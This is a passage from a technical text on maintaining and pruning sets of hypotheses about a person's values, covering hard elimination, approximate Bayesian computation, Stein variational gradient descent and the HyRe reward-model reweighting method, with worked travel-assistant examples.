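- Hard elimination deletes every hypothesis that contradicts an answer the person gave.
- Threshold pruning deletes hypotheses whose weight has fallen below a fixed level.
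- Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) simulates behaviour under a hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis if the result is close enough to what the person did.

Hard elimination and threshold pruning save computation when the system can already calculate likelihoods. ABC is for cases where it can't.

### Hard elimination

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) gives an example in which a person watches a delivery robot to learn its reward function. The robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud. If this was the best route, the penalty for mud must be at least twice the penalty for a step. Hard elimination deletes every hypothesis in which the mud penalty is smaller than that.

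Rejecting every hypothesis that mispredicts an answer is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule on the assumption that the person answering never makes a mistake. It eliminates hypotheses very fast. If each answer rules out half of those remaining, about eight answers eliminate a set of 200.

But if the person answers against their own utility 5% of the time, the true hypothesis survives eight answers with probability $0.95^8$, or about 0.66, 20 answers with probability 0.36, and 100 answers with probability 0.006. Once the system has deleted it, further answers can't bring it back, because multiplying a weight of zero always gives zero.

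A system that allows for the 5% error rate multiplies a hypothesis's weight by 0.95 if the hypothesis agrees with the answer and by 0.05 if it does not. One mistaken answer then reduces the true hypothesis's weight by a factor of 19 relative to a rival that agreed with that answer. The next answer that agrees with the true hypothesis but not with the rival reverses this reduction.

A repair that needs less computation is to delete a hypothesis only after several contradictions. If a hypothesis is allowed to contradict up to three of 20 answers, the true hypothesis survives with probability 0.98. A hypothesis that disagrees with the person half the time survives with probability 0.0013, so on average about 0.3 out of 200 such hypotheses would survive. Hypotheses close to the true one disagree less often and would mostly survive, as they should.

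### Choosing questions that remove the most

If answers delete hypotheses, it makes sense to ask the questions that delete the most. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used this idea to generate pairs of driving trajectories for people to compare. The method is called volume removal, after the volume of parameter space that an answer rules out. With a noisy choice model, an answer lowers weights instead of deleting hypotheses, and the volume removed is the total weight lost before rescaling. Since the person could give any of the answers, the system picks the question $Q$ that removes the most in the worst case:

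$$\max_Q\;\min_q\left(1-\sum_i\omega_i\,P(q\mid U_i,Q)\right)$$

Here $q$ is a possible answer. For a question with two answers, the best possible value is 0.5, which the system reaches whenever it assigns both answers equal probability.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) pointed out the flaw in *Asking Easy Questions*. A question can have two equally likely answers because the hypotheses disagree, or because every hypothesis predicts that the person will have no idea. Comparing a trip with an identical copy of itself scores 0.5, the maximum. They preferred information gain, which subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's utility function:

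$$\text{gain}(Q)=H\left(\sum_i\omega_i\,P(q\mid U_i,Q)\right)-\sum_i\omega_i\,H\left(P(q\mid U_i,Q)\right)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer. The travel assistant's five hypotheses, with equal weights, show the difference.

| Question | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Coach or fast train | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Cheapness 0.55 and speed 0.45, or the reverse | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Coach or an identical coach | 0.5 | 0 |

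Information gain therefore favours questions the person can answer easily, and it led to faster learning in experiments by Bıyık and colleagues. People are much less reliable when the options are close. If they instead made mistakes at the same rate on every question, the second term would be constant and the two criteria would choose the same two-answer questions.

### Pruning by weight

Threshold pruning deletes a hypothesis only after evidence against it has built up. Suppose 100 hypotheses share 82% of the weight and another 900 share the remaining 18%, at 0.0002 each. A threshold of 0.0005 deletes all 900. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one then moves 18% of the total weight to the leading 100 without any new evidence. This error is the same on every run and always favours hypotheses that are already ahead.

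Stochastic pruning avoids this systematic error. A hypothesis with weight $\omega$ below the threshold $c$ survives with probability $\omega/c$, and the system raises a survivor's weight to $c$. Its average weight is therefore still $(\omega/c)\times c=\omega$. In the example, about 360 of the 900 hypotheses survive, and their total weight averages 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Pruning shrinks the set by more than half but adds a small random error. Resampling is also a form of stochastic pruning, since on average it copies each hypothesis in proportion to its weight.

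The random error from stochastic pruning can be large when there are only a few hypotheses. After two coach bookings, the travel assistant gives $w=0.3$ a weight of 0.007. Suppose it prunes with a threshold of 0.01, and the person then takes the fast train ten times. If the assistant had kept all five hypotheses, it would give the coach a probability of 0.13 for the next booking. Threshold pruning always deletes $w=0.3$, so $w=0.5$ becomes the best remaining hypothesis and the assistant predicts 0.50. Stochastic pruning keeps $w=0.3$ with probability 0.71, in which case the assistant predicts about 0.13. Otherwise, it usually predicts 0.50 too.

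The average prediction under stochastic pruning is therefore still too high, even though the average weight was correct when the assistant pruned. The bias arises because rescaling divides by a random total. With many hypotheses near $w=0.3$, it would become small because about the right share of them would survive, whereas a fixed threshold could remove them all. A low weight also doesn't show how much is at stake if the hypothesis is true, which matters for decisions.

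### Approximate Bayesian computation

Every method so far needs the probability of the person's choice under a hypothesis. That probability may be impractical to compute when the choice model exists only as a program that simulates behaviour. For example, the program might simulate someone who scans a list of trips, forgets some of them and stops at the first acceptable one. The program is easy to run, but many different sequences of glances and lapses could end in the same booking, and computing the booking's probability means adding up the probabilities of all of them.

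Sisson, Fan and Beaumont (2018), in *Overview of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, describe the simplest version of ABC. For a system that learns values, it works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior.
2. Simulate the person's choices under this hypothesis.
3. Measure the distance between the simulated and observed choices, and keep the hypothesis if it is at most a tolerance $h$.
4. Repeat until enough hypotheses have passed.

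With $h=0$, a hypothesis passes only if its simulation reproduces the observed choices exactly. The probability of this is, by definition, the hypothesis's likelihood. The accepted hypotheses are therefore a sample from the exact posterior, obtained without calculating any likelihoods.

Suppose the person booked the coach in seven of ten trips. If the travel assistant accepted only simulations with the same choices in the same order, about one in 3,000 would pass. Its hypotheses treat every booking alike, so the order carries no information about $w$. The assistant can therefore compare just the number of coach bookings. About one simulation in 25 then passes, and the posterior doesn't change. A number that replaces the full data is called a summary statistic, and it is sufficient if it loses no information about the parameters.

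A larger tolerance raises the acceptance rate further, but it does change the answer.

| Tolerance | Coach bookings accepted | Simulations accepted | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.7$ | $w=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 6 to 8 | 14% | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 5 to 9 | 30% | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

At a tolerance of 2, $w=0.7$ overtakes $w=0.5$, and a hypothesis that was practically ruled out has a weight of 0.11. Sisson and colleagues show that the result is exactly an average of the posteriors for all the accepted outcomes, weighted by how often each outcome occurs in simulations from the prior. Here nine coach bookings occur much more often than seven and make up 36% of the accepted simulations, so the result moves towards the posterior for nine.

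Their example estimates the density of tiny particles in steel from the 112 visible in a slice. Requiring the simulation to produce exactly 112 accepted 0.5% of five million draws. Tolerances of 10 and 20 raised the acceptance rate to 10.5% and 20.5%, but made the posterior visibly too wide. A loose tolerance can widen the posterior considerably even when there is only one parameter and the summary is almost ideal. In a genetics example from *Approximate Bayesian Computation sequential Monte Carlo via random forests* (Dinh, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), keeping the closest 500 of 10,000 simulations gave a variance of 1.46, where the correct value was 0.67.

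### Summaries that hide the behaviour

When the summary isn't sufficient, the algorithm converges to the posterior given the summary, not the full data, even as the tolerance goes to zero. Suppose a person takes the coach on all ten of their leisure trips and the fast train on all ten of their work trips. The summary "ten coach bookings out of twenty" fits $w=0.5$ best, so the assistant concludes that the person is indifferent between price and speed. If it counted leisure and work trips separately, a simulation under $w=0.5$ would match about once in a million attempts, which would be a clear sign that one fixed $w$ can't describe this person.

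*Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Kangasrääsiö, Athukorala and colleagues, 2016) was an early application of ABC to complex models of computer users. It used data on 21 people searching for an item in an eight-item menu, where the item was sometimes missing. The simulated user learns where to look by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for time spent and a large reward for the right answer. The researchers fixed these rewards in advance and inferred the user's cognitive limits, so the study is about the parameters of a choice model and not about values.

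One simulation took about six hours, because the simulated user needed 20 million practice searches for each new parameter value. Plain rejection would have been too slow, so the researchers used a variant called BOLFI, which fits a regression to the distances already measured and runs the next simulation at a parameter value likely to give a small distance. With BOLFI, 100 simulations were enough to estimate how long the eye rests on each item.

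An earlier version of the model used 400 milliseconds, a value from the literature, and predicted an average search time of 1.49 seconds. ABC estimated 244 milliseconds, and with that value the model predicted 0.93 seconds, almost exactly the observed 0.92. But the summary had combined searches where the item was present with searches where it was missing, and for missing items the predicted times were four to six times too long.

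The researchers then compared the two kinds of search separately and added features to the model one at a time. The table shows average search times in milliseconds.

| Model | Item missing | Item present |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 490 | 970 |
| Original model, refitted | 1,500 | 770 |
| With a delay for clicking | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| With memory of the menu as well | 570 | 980 |
| With peripheral vision as well | 640 | 1,000 |

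The better summary exposed the problem, but refitting the original model did not solve it. Most of the improvement for missing items came from letting the model's users remember a menu they had seen before. A system that inferred values from the same clicks without allowing for memory might conclude that people who gave up quickly didn't care about finding the item.

Including every conceivable statistic to avoid such problems can also distort the posterior. Dinh and colleagues warn that when statistics are noisy or uninformative, simulations fail on irrelevant differences. They therefore train random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, to predict the parameters from the statistics. The trees make little use of statistics that don't help, so it is safer to include many, but the relevant one still has to be among them.

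### Reducing the tolerance in stages

Plain ABC wastes most of its simulations on implausible hypotheses from the prior. Sequential ABC starts with a large tolerance and reduces it in stages, reweighting, resampling and moving the particles at each one. This resembles tempering, with the tolerance in place of the exponent. The acceptance rule for moves is also the same, except that it replaces the likelihood with the share of simulations that land close to the data.

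*Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (Masini, Viscardi and Baccini, 2026) extends this to data that arrive one observation at a time. When an observation arrives, LF-IBIS adds one simulated step to each particle's existing simulated histories and updates the weights. Between observations, it lowers the tolerance. It infers how an environment responds to actions, and uses this to infer the best policy. The reward is already given, so the method does not infer anyone's values.

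Masini and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated clinical trial with 48 patients, where it had to learn the probability of remission with and without treatment. They chose a problem with a known exact posterior so they could measure the distance between it and the algorithm's approximation, with zero meaning a perfect match. They tried a detailed summary, the frequency of each outcome under each treatment, and a coarse one, the total discounted reward. They also tried two ways to decide how far to reduce the tolerance, one based on the ESS and the other on the number of distinct particles left after resampling. The distances are averages over ten runs.

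| Method | Distance, detailed summary | Time | Distance, coarse summary | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ABC | 0.0001 | 13 seconds | 0.1335 | 4 minutes |
| LF-IBIS, ESS | 0.0033 | 23 minutes | 0.0178 | 16 minutes |
| LF-IBIS, distinct particles | 0.0026 | 29 minutes | 0.0031 | 27 minutes |

With the detailed summary, plain ABC was much faster and much closer to the exact posterior. LF-IBIS was better only with the coarse summary, probably because it compares the running total after every patient, which gives more information than the final total alone. This is still useful because good summaries are hard to find for complicated behaviour. Counting distinct particles gave more accurate results than using the ESS, which fits the earlier point that the ESS can't detect copies.

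Masini and colleagues note that LF-IBIS gave slightly narrower posteriors than the exact calculation. This narrowing is an approximation error, and it makes the system overconfident. They say it is to be expected because LF-IBIS processes the data in sequence, but for fixed parameters, Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whether the data arrive one by one or all at once.

They also soften the cutoff. A simulation within the tolerance $\epsilon$ has a weight of 1, and one at a larger distance $d$ has a weight of $\exp(-d/\epsilon^2)$, so particles that narrowly miss can still be compared. This matters mainly in the early stages, because a simulation just outside the tolerance has a weight of 0.37 when $\epsilon=1$, but only about $10^{-20}$ at the final tolerance of 0.02165.

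In principle, one could use LF-IBIS for value learning by replacing the simulated patients with a simulated person who chooses according to each utility hypothesis, but the computation would be a serious obstacle. LF-IBIS used at least 50,000 particles, with 50 simulated histories each. If each new hypothesis took six hours of training, as in the menu study, moving 50,000 particles once would take about 34 years on a single processor.

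Neural networks can reduce the number of simulations needed by learning the likelihood or the posterior from simulated examples. In *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference*, Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues (2021) compared such methods with plain and sequential ABC on ten problems, using 1,000 to 100,000 simulations. The neural methods generally did better with small and moderate numbers of simulations, and sequential versions usually needed fewer simulations than non-sequential ones, but no method was best in every case. Masini and colleagues did not include a neural method in their comparison.

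### Resetting the filter

Sometimes every hypothesis in the set predicts badly. Hard elimination then leaves an empty set, and ABC accepts almost nothing. In a weighted set, rescaling hides the problem, so the system has to look at the total weight beforehand:

$$S_t=\sum_i\omega_{i,t-1}\,P(\text{choice}_t\mid U_i)$$

This is the probability that the whole set gave to the latest choice.

The particle filter of Lee and colleagues performs this check. Its particles stand for what a person may believe about a robot's reward function, and the robot uses them to decide what to demonstrate next. A demonstration or a wrong test answer rules out a region of reward functions, as in the mud example. The filter keeps the hypotheses in that region but lowers their weights, more so the further they are from the permitted side. Keeping them allows for a person who seemed to understand a demonstration and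 then fails a test on it. If the total weight before rescaling falls below a threshold, the filter resets. Otherwise it rescales the weights and resamples if the ESS is low.

In a study with 206 participants, the full teaching method reduced regret in predicting the robot's behaviour by 43%, from 0.42 to 0.24, compared with demonstrations chosen in advance. The full method also added tests, feedback and extra demonstrations, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the reset.

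The threshold is hard to set because a set of hypotheses can predict a series of choices badly without giving any single choice a very low probability. In the earlier example, resampling left the travel assistant with two copies of $w=0.7$ and three of $w=0.9$ just before ten fast train bookings. This set gives the first booking a probability of 0.058 and each later one between 0.10 and 0.12, so a threshold of 0.01 never triggers a reset. Yet it gives all ten bookings together a probability of about $2\times10^{-10}$, while the original five hypotheses would have given them $3\times10^{-4}$. Tracking the combined probability of several choices would reveal the problem.

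The threshold also has to depend on the question. If someone picks one of 1,000 similar trips, even the true hypothesis gives that choice a probability of about 0.001. The system can find a reasonable threshold by simulating choices from its hypotheses and checking how often $S_t$ is as low as the observed value.

The right response to the alarm depends on its cause. If resampling or pruning has removed good hypotheses, the system can draw a new set from the prior and recalculate the weights from all the stored choices. For the travel assistant, this would restore $w=0.3$, which resampling had lost. If the person's tastes have changed, using all the stored choices would bring back outdated evidence, so the system should give more weight to recent ones. If the person cares about something that no parameter represents, new hypotheses drawn from the same prior will also predict badly, so the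 system needs a new parameter.

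## Keeping the hypotheses different from one another

A reset repairs a set that has already lost the hypotheses it needs. A system can also try to prevent the loss by keeping its particles different from one another. This requires measuring how different two hypotheses are, which can be done in several ways.

### Three kinds of diversity

- Parameter diversity is the distance between the parameter vectors.
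- Predictive diversity is the difference between the probabilities that the hypotheses give to the person's choices.
- Decision diversity is the difference between the actions that the hypotheses recommend. A good measure is the utility lost under one hypothesis when the system follows the other.

These can disagree completely. Suppose $\beta=5$ and the travel assistant has separate weights for cheapness, speed and comfort, which no longer have to sum to one.

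| Two weight vectors | Distance | Choice | Probability of the first option | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.3, 0) and (2, 3, 0) | 3.24 | Fast train or coach | 0.62 and 0.99 | Train under both |
| (0.49, 0.51, 0) and (0.51, 0.49, 0) | 0.03 | Fast train or coach | 0.52 and 0.48 | Train, coach |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.85 | Flight or sleeper | 0.95 and 0.05 | Flight, sleeper |

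In the top row, one vector is ten times the other, so they are the same utility function up to scale and always lead to the same recommended trip. Their predictions differ only because $\beta$ is fixed. If $\beta$ were 0.5 for the larger vector, the predictions would match.

The vectors in the middle row are almost identical but lead to opposite choices of trip. However, choosing the wrong trip loses only 0.02 in utility. When utility is a weighted sum of features, this loss can never exceed the distance between the weight vectors times the distance between the two trips' feature scores. A neural network has no such useful limit, because a small change in its parameters can change its output a lot.

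The bottom row repeats the earlier case in which speed and comfort had always gone together. The two hypotheses predict every past booking equally well, so their predictive diversity is zero on the old routes, but it is large on the new one. Predictive diversity therefore depends on which choices the system uses to measure it.

Mac Donald, Sisson and Pathiraja (2025) note in *Convergence Aspects of Hybrid Kernel SVGD* that two neural networks can also have very similar outputs even when their parameters are far apart. They credit D'Angelo and colleagues with the idea of pushing networks apart according to their outputs rather than their parameters, which gave better results in image classification.

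### Stein variational gradient descent

Liu and Wang (2016), in *Stein Variational Gradient Descent*, introduced a method, SVGD for short, that moves equally weighted particles towards the posterior while pushing them away from one another. If particle $i$ has parameters $\theta_i$, one step is

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\ln P(\theta_j\mid D)+\nabla_{\theta_j}k(\theta_j,\theta_i)\Big]$$

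Here $\eta$ is the step size, and the kernel $k(\theta,\theta')=\exp(-\|\theta-\theta'\|^2/h)$ measures how close two particles are. It is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth $h$.

The first term pulls particle $i$ towards high posterior probability, using the gradients of all the particles and giving nearby ones the most weight. The second term equals $\frac{2}{h}(\theta_i-\theta_j)\,k(\theta_j,\theta_i)$, which pushes particle $i$ directly away from particle $j$. As *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* points out, this kernel acts in parameter space, so the method enforces parameter diversity but not the other two kinds.

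Suppose the person has booked the coach on seven of ten trips, and the travel assistant starts from a uniform prior over $w$. The posterior peaks at $w=0.585$, and the log posterior has gradient $100\times(0.7-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing the coach under $w$. Two particles are at $w=0.5$ and $w=0.6$, with $h=0.02$ and $\eta=0.005$. The kernel between them is 0.607.

| | Particle at 0.5 | Particle at 0.6 |
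|---|---|---|
| Its own gradient | 20.0 | −3.1 |
| The other's gradient × 0.607 | −1.9 | 12.1 |
| Push from the other | −6.1 | 6.1 |
| Sum divided by two | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| New position | 0.530 | 0.638 |

The particle at 0.6 is past the peak, so its own gradient points back down. It still moves up because the push and the other particle's gradient are stronger. The midpoint of the pair moves from 0.550 to 0.584, almost exactly onto the peak, and the gap widens from 0.100 to 0.108. Without the push, the gap would have shrunk to 0.077. Further steps leave the particles about 0.12 apart. Their standard deviation is then 0.059, compared with 0.074 for the posterior.

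With a single particle, there are no others to repel it, so the method climbs to a peak of the posterior. It has no acceptance test and uses no random numbers after initialization. It needs a gradient, so it cannot handle hypotheses such as words or causal graphs, or choice models that exist only as simulators. Each step also uses every past choice, although Liu and Wang suggest estimating the gradient from a random subset of them.

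The standard method still has trouble with separate peaks. *Annealed Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2021) tested it on a one-dimensional mixture of five normal distributions, and all the particles ended up in the peak nearest their starting point, whatever the bandwidth. A set of particles that started among the speed hypotheses could therefore spread out there and never reach the comfort hypotheses. Even when particles reach several peaks, the number in each may not match that peak's probability.

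### Variance collapse in many dimensions

*Message Passing Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) reported that for a simple normal distribution the particles had the right mean but too little variance, and that this error grew with the number of dimensions. An assistant with this fault would make reasonable average predictions but be overconfident, so it would stop asking questions too early.

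To see how the collapse happens, suppose the posterior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in each of $d$ directions, and there are fewer particles than dimensions. In many dimensions the particles lie nearly at right angles to one another, so every pair is about the same distance apart. If $h$ equals the typical squared distance, the kernel is about $1/e$ for every pair.

Each particle's own gradient pulls it towards the centre with strength 1. Since the particles average to zero, the other gradients together cancel $1/e$ of this pull. If the particles have variance $v$ in each direction, the total push outwards has strength $N/(e\,v\,d)$. The two forces balance when

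$$1-\frac{1}{e}=\frac{N}{e\,v\,d},\qquad\text{so}\qquad v=\frac{N}{(e-1)\,d}\approx0.58\,\frac{N}{d}$$

With 200 particles and 1,000 parameters, $v$ is about 0.12 when it should be 1, and the standard deviation is about a third of the correct value.

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2019) derived this formula in *Towards Characterizing the High-dimensional Bias of Kernel-based Particle Inference Algorithms* and found that it matched their simulations. When particles outnumber dimensions, the variance approaches the correct value from below as $N/d$ grows.

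They traced the collapse to two causes acting together. The estimate of the pull is noisy in many dimensions, and it comes from the same particles that the method is moving, so the errors do not average out over the steps. Removing either cause restored the correct variance, but neither repair was practical. One needed extra particles in proportion to $d$. The other drew fresh particles at every step and moved them through all the earlier steps, so the computation grew with the square of the number of steps. *Understanding the Variance Collapse of SVGD in High Dimensions* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2022) is the later account of this work.

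The collapse can be severe well below 1,000 dimensions. *Particle-based Variational Inference with Preconditioned Functional Gradient Flow* (2022) reports a variance of 0.35 in 20 dimensions, where the correct value was 1. A linear kernel gave 1.01, but the starting particles and the target were both normal, the case that suits a linear kernel.

Adding particles may not solve every problem. *Quantitative Local Convergence of Mean-Field Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2026) studies the limit of infinitely many particles and finds that its convergence guarantee weakens exponentially with dimension, unless the target distribution also becomes smoother as dimension grows. The guarantee's sharpness is still a conjecture, so actual convergence could be better than the guarantee implies.

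### Proposed remedies

One remedy, proposed by Priser, Bianchi and Salim (2024) in *Long-time asymptotics of noisy SVGD outside the population limit*, is to add a second pull from each particle's own gradient and a random step of matching size. Noise added after resampling made the posterior too wide, but here the extra pull offsets the noise. They prove that the particles' long-run distribution approaches the target as the number of particles grows. When they repeated Ba and colleagues' experiment, the noisy version avoided the collapse. They leave open how much noise to use and how fast the method converges.

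Other remedies work in fewer dimensions at a time. *Sliced Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2020) calculates the push along one-dimensional projections, where it does not weaken. With 50, 100 or 200 particles, this recovered the correct variance in every dimension tested. *Grassmann Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2022) also projects the particles into fewer dimensions. Mac Donald and colleagues found that the sliced version took much longer to run. Message passing instead splits the posterior into small groups of related parameters. This has the drawback noted for weather filters, because one booking can involve several groups.

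*Stein transport for Bayesian inference* (2024) describes a method with the opposite problem, in which the particles spread too widely. Running about 20 SVGD steps between the method's own steps gave a fairly accurate variance.

The remedy that takes the least computation is to multiply the push by a constant $c$. Mac Donald and colleagues used $c=\sqrt d$ to train neural networks on ten data sets, and the log-likelihood of the test data improved on all ten. The stronger push also brought the particles closer to reference samples from a slower, more reliable method on seven of the eight data sets that had them.

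They note that the best constant should depend on the number of particles, and the balance calculation is consistent with this. For the normal example, the exact correction is $c=(e-1)d/N$. With 50 particles, this is 3.4 for 100 dimensions and 34 for 1,000, while $\sqrt d$ gives 10 and 32. The square root would therefore be nearly three times too large for 100 dimensions and about right for 1,000.

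Attraction and repulsion can also replace resampling in a particle filter. In *Resampling-free Particle Filters in High-dimensions*, Boopathy, Muppidi and colleagues (2024) let particles with above-average likelihood attract the others and particles with below-average likelihood repel them, so no particle becomes a copy of another. On an artificial problem with a fixed unknown vector, which resembles human values that don't change, the method's divergence from the true posterior was about a tenth of a standard filter's at the highest dimension tested. But they measured divergence by fitting a normal distribution to the particles, which cannot show whether the particles missed a peak of the posterior, and their error bound grows exponentially with time.

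No published work appears to apply SVGD to a posterior over a person's reward function. *Stein Variational Policy Gradient* (2017) and *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) apply it to policies, which are rules for acting, when the measure of success is already given. The closest work on rewards is *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which doesn't use interacting particles. It approximates the posterior over the long-run values $Q^*$ and then calculates the rewards from these in one step, because going from rewards to $Q^*$ takes far more computation. SVGD would face the same problem, since it needs a gradient for every particle at every step. For comparisons scored by a weighted sum of features, the gradient is easy to calculate, so there is no obvious obstacle to trying SVGD.

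### HyRe and its hundred reward heads

A system that starts with varied hypotheses may not need to push them apart later. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to reward models, the neural networks that score a chatbot's answers. Their method, HyRe, attaches up to 100 small output layers, called heads, to one large network. Each head is a utility hypothesis. The heads share most of the computation, and adding all 100 to a network of two billion parameters increases the parameter count by 0.03%.

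All the heads train on the same comparisons between answers, from a standard data set, UltraFeedback. To keep the heads different, HyRe adds to each one the output of a fixed network with random parameters. A head can learn to cancel this output on the training data, but the heads still tend to make different predictions on new inputs.

To adapt to a particular user, HyRe starts from equal weights and collects a few labelled comparisons. If head $k$ gets $L_k$ of them wrong, its new weight is

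$$\omega_k=\frac{\exp(-L_k)}{\sum_j\exp(-L_j)}$$

Each mistake therefore divides a head's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. HyRe then scores new answers by taking the weighted average of the heads' scores.

Lee and colleagues describe the rule as generalised Bayesian inference, in which any measure of error can replace the negative log-likelihood. For comparisons, it is also ordinary Bayesian inference with an unusual choice model, in which the person answers against their own utility with the same probability $r$ on every question. Under this model, Bayes' rule multiplies a head's weight by $r/(1-r)$ for each answer the head predicts incorrectly. HyRe multiplies it by $1/e$, which corresponds to $r \approx 0.27$, so it updates as if about 27% of the person's answers were wrong.

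That makes HyRe cautious. Suppose that after five comparisons, 10 heads have made no mistakes, 40 have made one and 50 have made two. HyRe gives the 10 heads with no mistakes 32% of the weight. If it assumed an error rate of 5%, it would give them 82%.

Lee and colleagues also tried dividing $L_k$ by a temperature $\tau$. The standard $\tau=1$ worked best with five or more examples. At 0.1 or below, nearly all the weight went to one head, and at 5 or above the weights were almost equal. A temperature of 0.1 corresponds to an assumed error rate of about one wrong answer in 22,000, and a temperature of 5 to one of 45%.

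They compared the rule, which counts mistakes, with one based on cross-entropy, the negative log-likelihood under the heads' own predicted probabilities. With ten examples, counting mistakes gave 71.3% accuracy on one data set and cross-entropy gave 62.3%. On two other data sets, counting mistakes was ahead by two to three points. But with a single example, cross-entropy was ahead on two of the three. Under cross-entropy, one mislabelled example can remove almost all of a confident head's weight, whereas counting mistakes limits the loss. The result favours one choice model over another and is not evidence against Bayes' rule.

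On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, HyRe received labelled examples from each data set in the benchmark. The table shows overall accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Two-billion-parameter model | Eight-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4 | 94.0 |
| Heads weighted equally | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| HyRe, 1 example per data set | 86.5 | 94.3 |
| HyRe, 5 examples | 88.5 | 94.7 |
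| HyRe, 10 examples | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| Best weights, chosen on the test data | 93.1 | 97.2 |

The smaller model needed five examples just to match the original with none, and ten to gain 1.3 points. The last row shows that the heads contained much more useful variation than HyRe could find with a few examples. The targets are data sets, such as requests that a chatbot should refuse, so the test is weak evidence of how well HyRe fits an individual person.

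Another test used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Weighting the heads for harmlessness with HyRe raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7% and lowered helpfulness accuracy from 66.3% to 64.2%. Retraining the model on harmlessness reached 73.3% on harmlessness but only 32.1% on helpfulness. HyRe lost much less helpfulness accuracy, but its best mixture of heads was still far from the harmlessness labeller's preferences.

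Reweighting also gave no improvement over equal weights on four data sets from WILDS, a benchmark in which the test data differ from the training data. Lee and colleagues suspect that no mixture of the heads gave the right answer on these data sets. They have no guarantee that training keeps the heads different, and disagreement between heads cannot reveal an error they all share.

### Reserved places in the set

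HyRe never deletes a head, so even a low-weight hypothesis stays in the set. A stratified set preserves kinds of hypothesis instead. The system divides the hypotheses into kinds, gives each kind a fixed number of places, and resamples only within a kind. (Stratified resampling is a different technique, which spreads out the random draws without reserving places.) Zhi-Xuan and colleagues stratified their starting set in this way for their accuracy tests, giving each goal ten particles.

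Suppose the posterior probability that the person cares mainly about comfort is 2%, and the assistant has places for 100 hypotheses. Multinomial resampling would keep two comfort hypotheses on average, and none 13% of the time. If the assistant reserves 20 places for comfort hypotheses, it always keeps 20 of them.

To keep the probabilities right, each comfort particle gets a weight of $0.02/20=0.001$, and each of the other 80 gets $0.98/80=0.01225$. After a new choice, the assistant multiplies every weight by its likelihood as usual. When it resamples within a kind, it divides that kind's total weight equally among the copies. The unequal starting weights lower the ESS modestly, from 100 to 83.

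Keeping the comfort hypotheses helps when the evidence changes. If the person's next few bookings are 50 times as likely under the comfort hypotheses as under the rest, the probability of comfort rises from 2% to 51%. If the set had lost every comfort hypothesis, that probability would stay at zero.

Someone has to choose which kinds of hypothesis get reserved places. Grouping hypotheses by the trip they recommend protects decision diversity, and a system can reserve more places for kinds that would matter a great deal if true. Quality-diversity search, an evolutionary method, fills a similar set of places automatically. But reserved places only protect kinds that someone has thought of, and even 20 comfort hypotheses may not include the one that fits if their parameter values are poor.

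A related rule prevents particles from being too close together. If the system deletes one of two near-identical hypotheses, it should add the deleted hypothesis's weight to the one it keeps, as open-ended SIPS did with identical words. This frees a place for another hypothesis and barely changes the probabilities, provided the two make nearly the same predictions about future choices as well as past ones.

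### Diversity against the evidence

The main objection to forced diversity is that it overrepresents implausible hypotheses relative to the evidence. If the assistant above weighted its 100 particles equally, it would put the probability of comfort at 20%, ten times too high. After the same new bookings, the probability would rise to 93% instead of 51%.

Mac Donald and colleagues calculated how a stronger push in SVGD distorts the resulting distribution. With infinitely many particles, multiplying the push by $c$ leads to a distribution proportional to the posterior raised to the power $1/c$. At $c=2$, a hypothesis with a hundredth of the peak's probability density ends up with a tenth. This halves the weight of each past choice as evidence and flattens the prior in the same way. With few particles and many dimensions, this distortion can offset variance collapse, but nothing guarantees that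 the two errors are the same size.

Importance weights can correct this distortion. As with newly proposed hypotheses, the system weights each particle by its prior times its likelihood, divided by $q$, the density that the particles follow. An overcrowded region has a high $q$, so its particles get low weights. This correction works only if $q$ is known and not too far from the posterior.

A stratified set needs no separate density, because the system chose the number of places itself and can track the total weight of each kind. For the stronger push, the limiting $q$ is known up to a constant, and the weights become $(P(U_i)P(D\mid U_i))^{1-1/c}$. But this limit assumes infinitely many particles, and even if it held exactly, a few particles would carry almost all the weight when there are many parameters. For a normal posterior with $d$ parameters and $c=2$, the ESS is $0.866^d$ times the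 number of particles, so 1,000 particles have an ESS of about 237 with ten parameters and about 1 with fifty.

Importance weighting corrects a set of particles that is too wide much better than one that is too narrow. When the particles and the posterior are both normally distributed, the weights have infinite variance if the particles' variance is less than half the posterior's. This would be true of the SVGD particles with variance 0.35 even if their density were known. This is a reason to prefer somewhat too much diversity to too little, as long as the weights are available.

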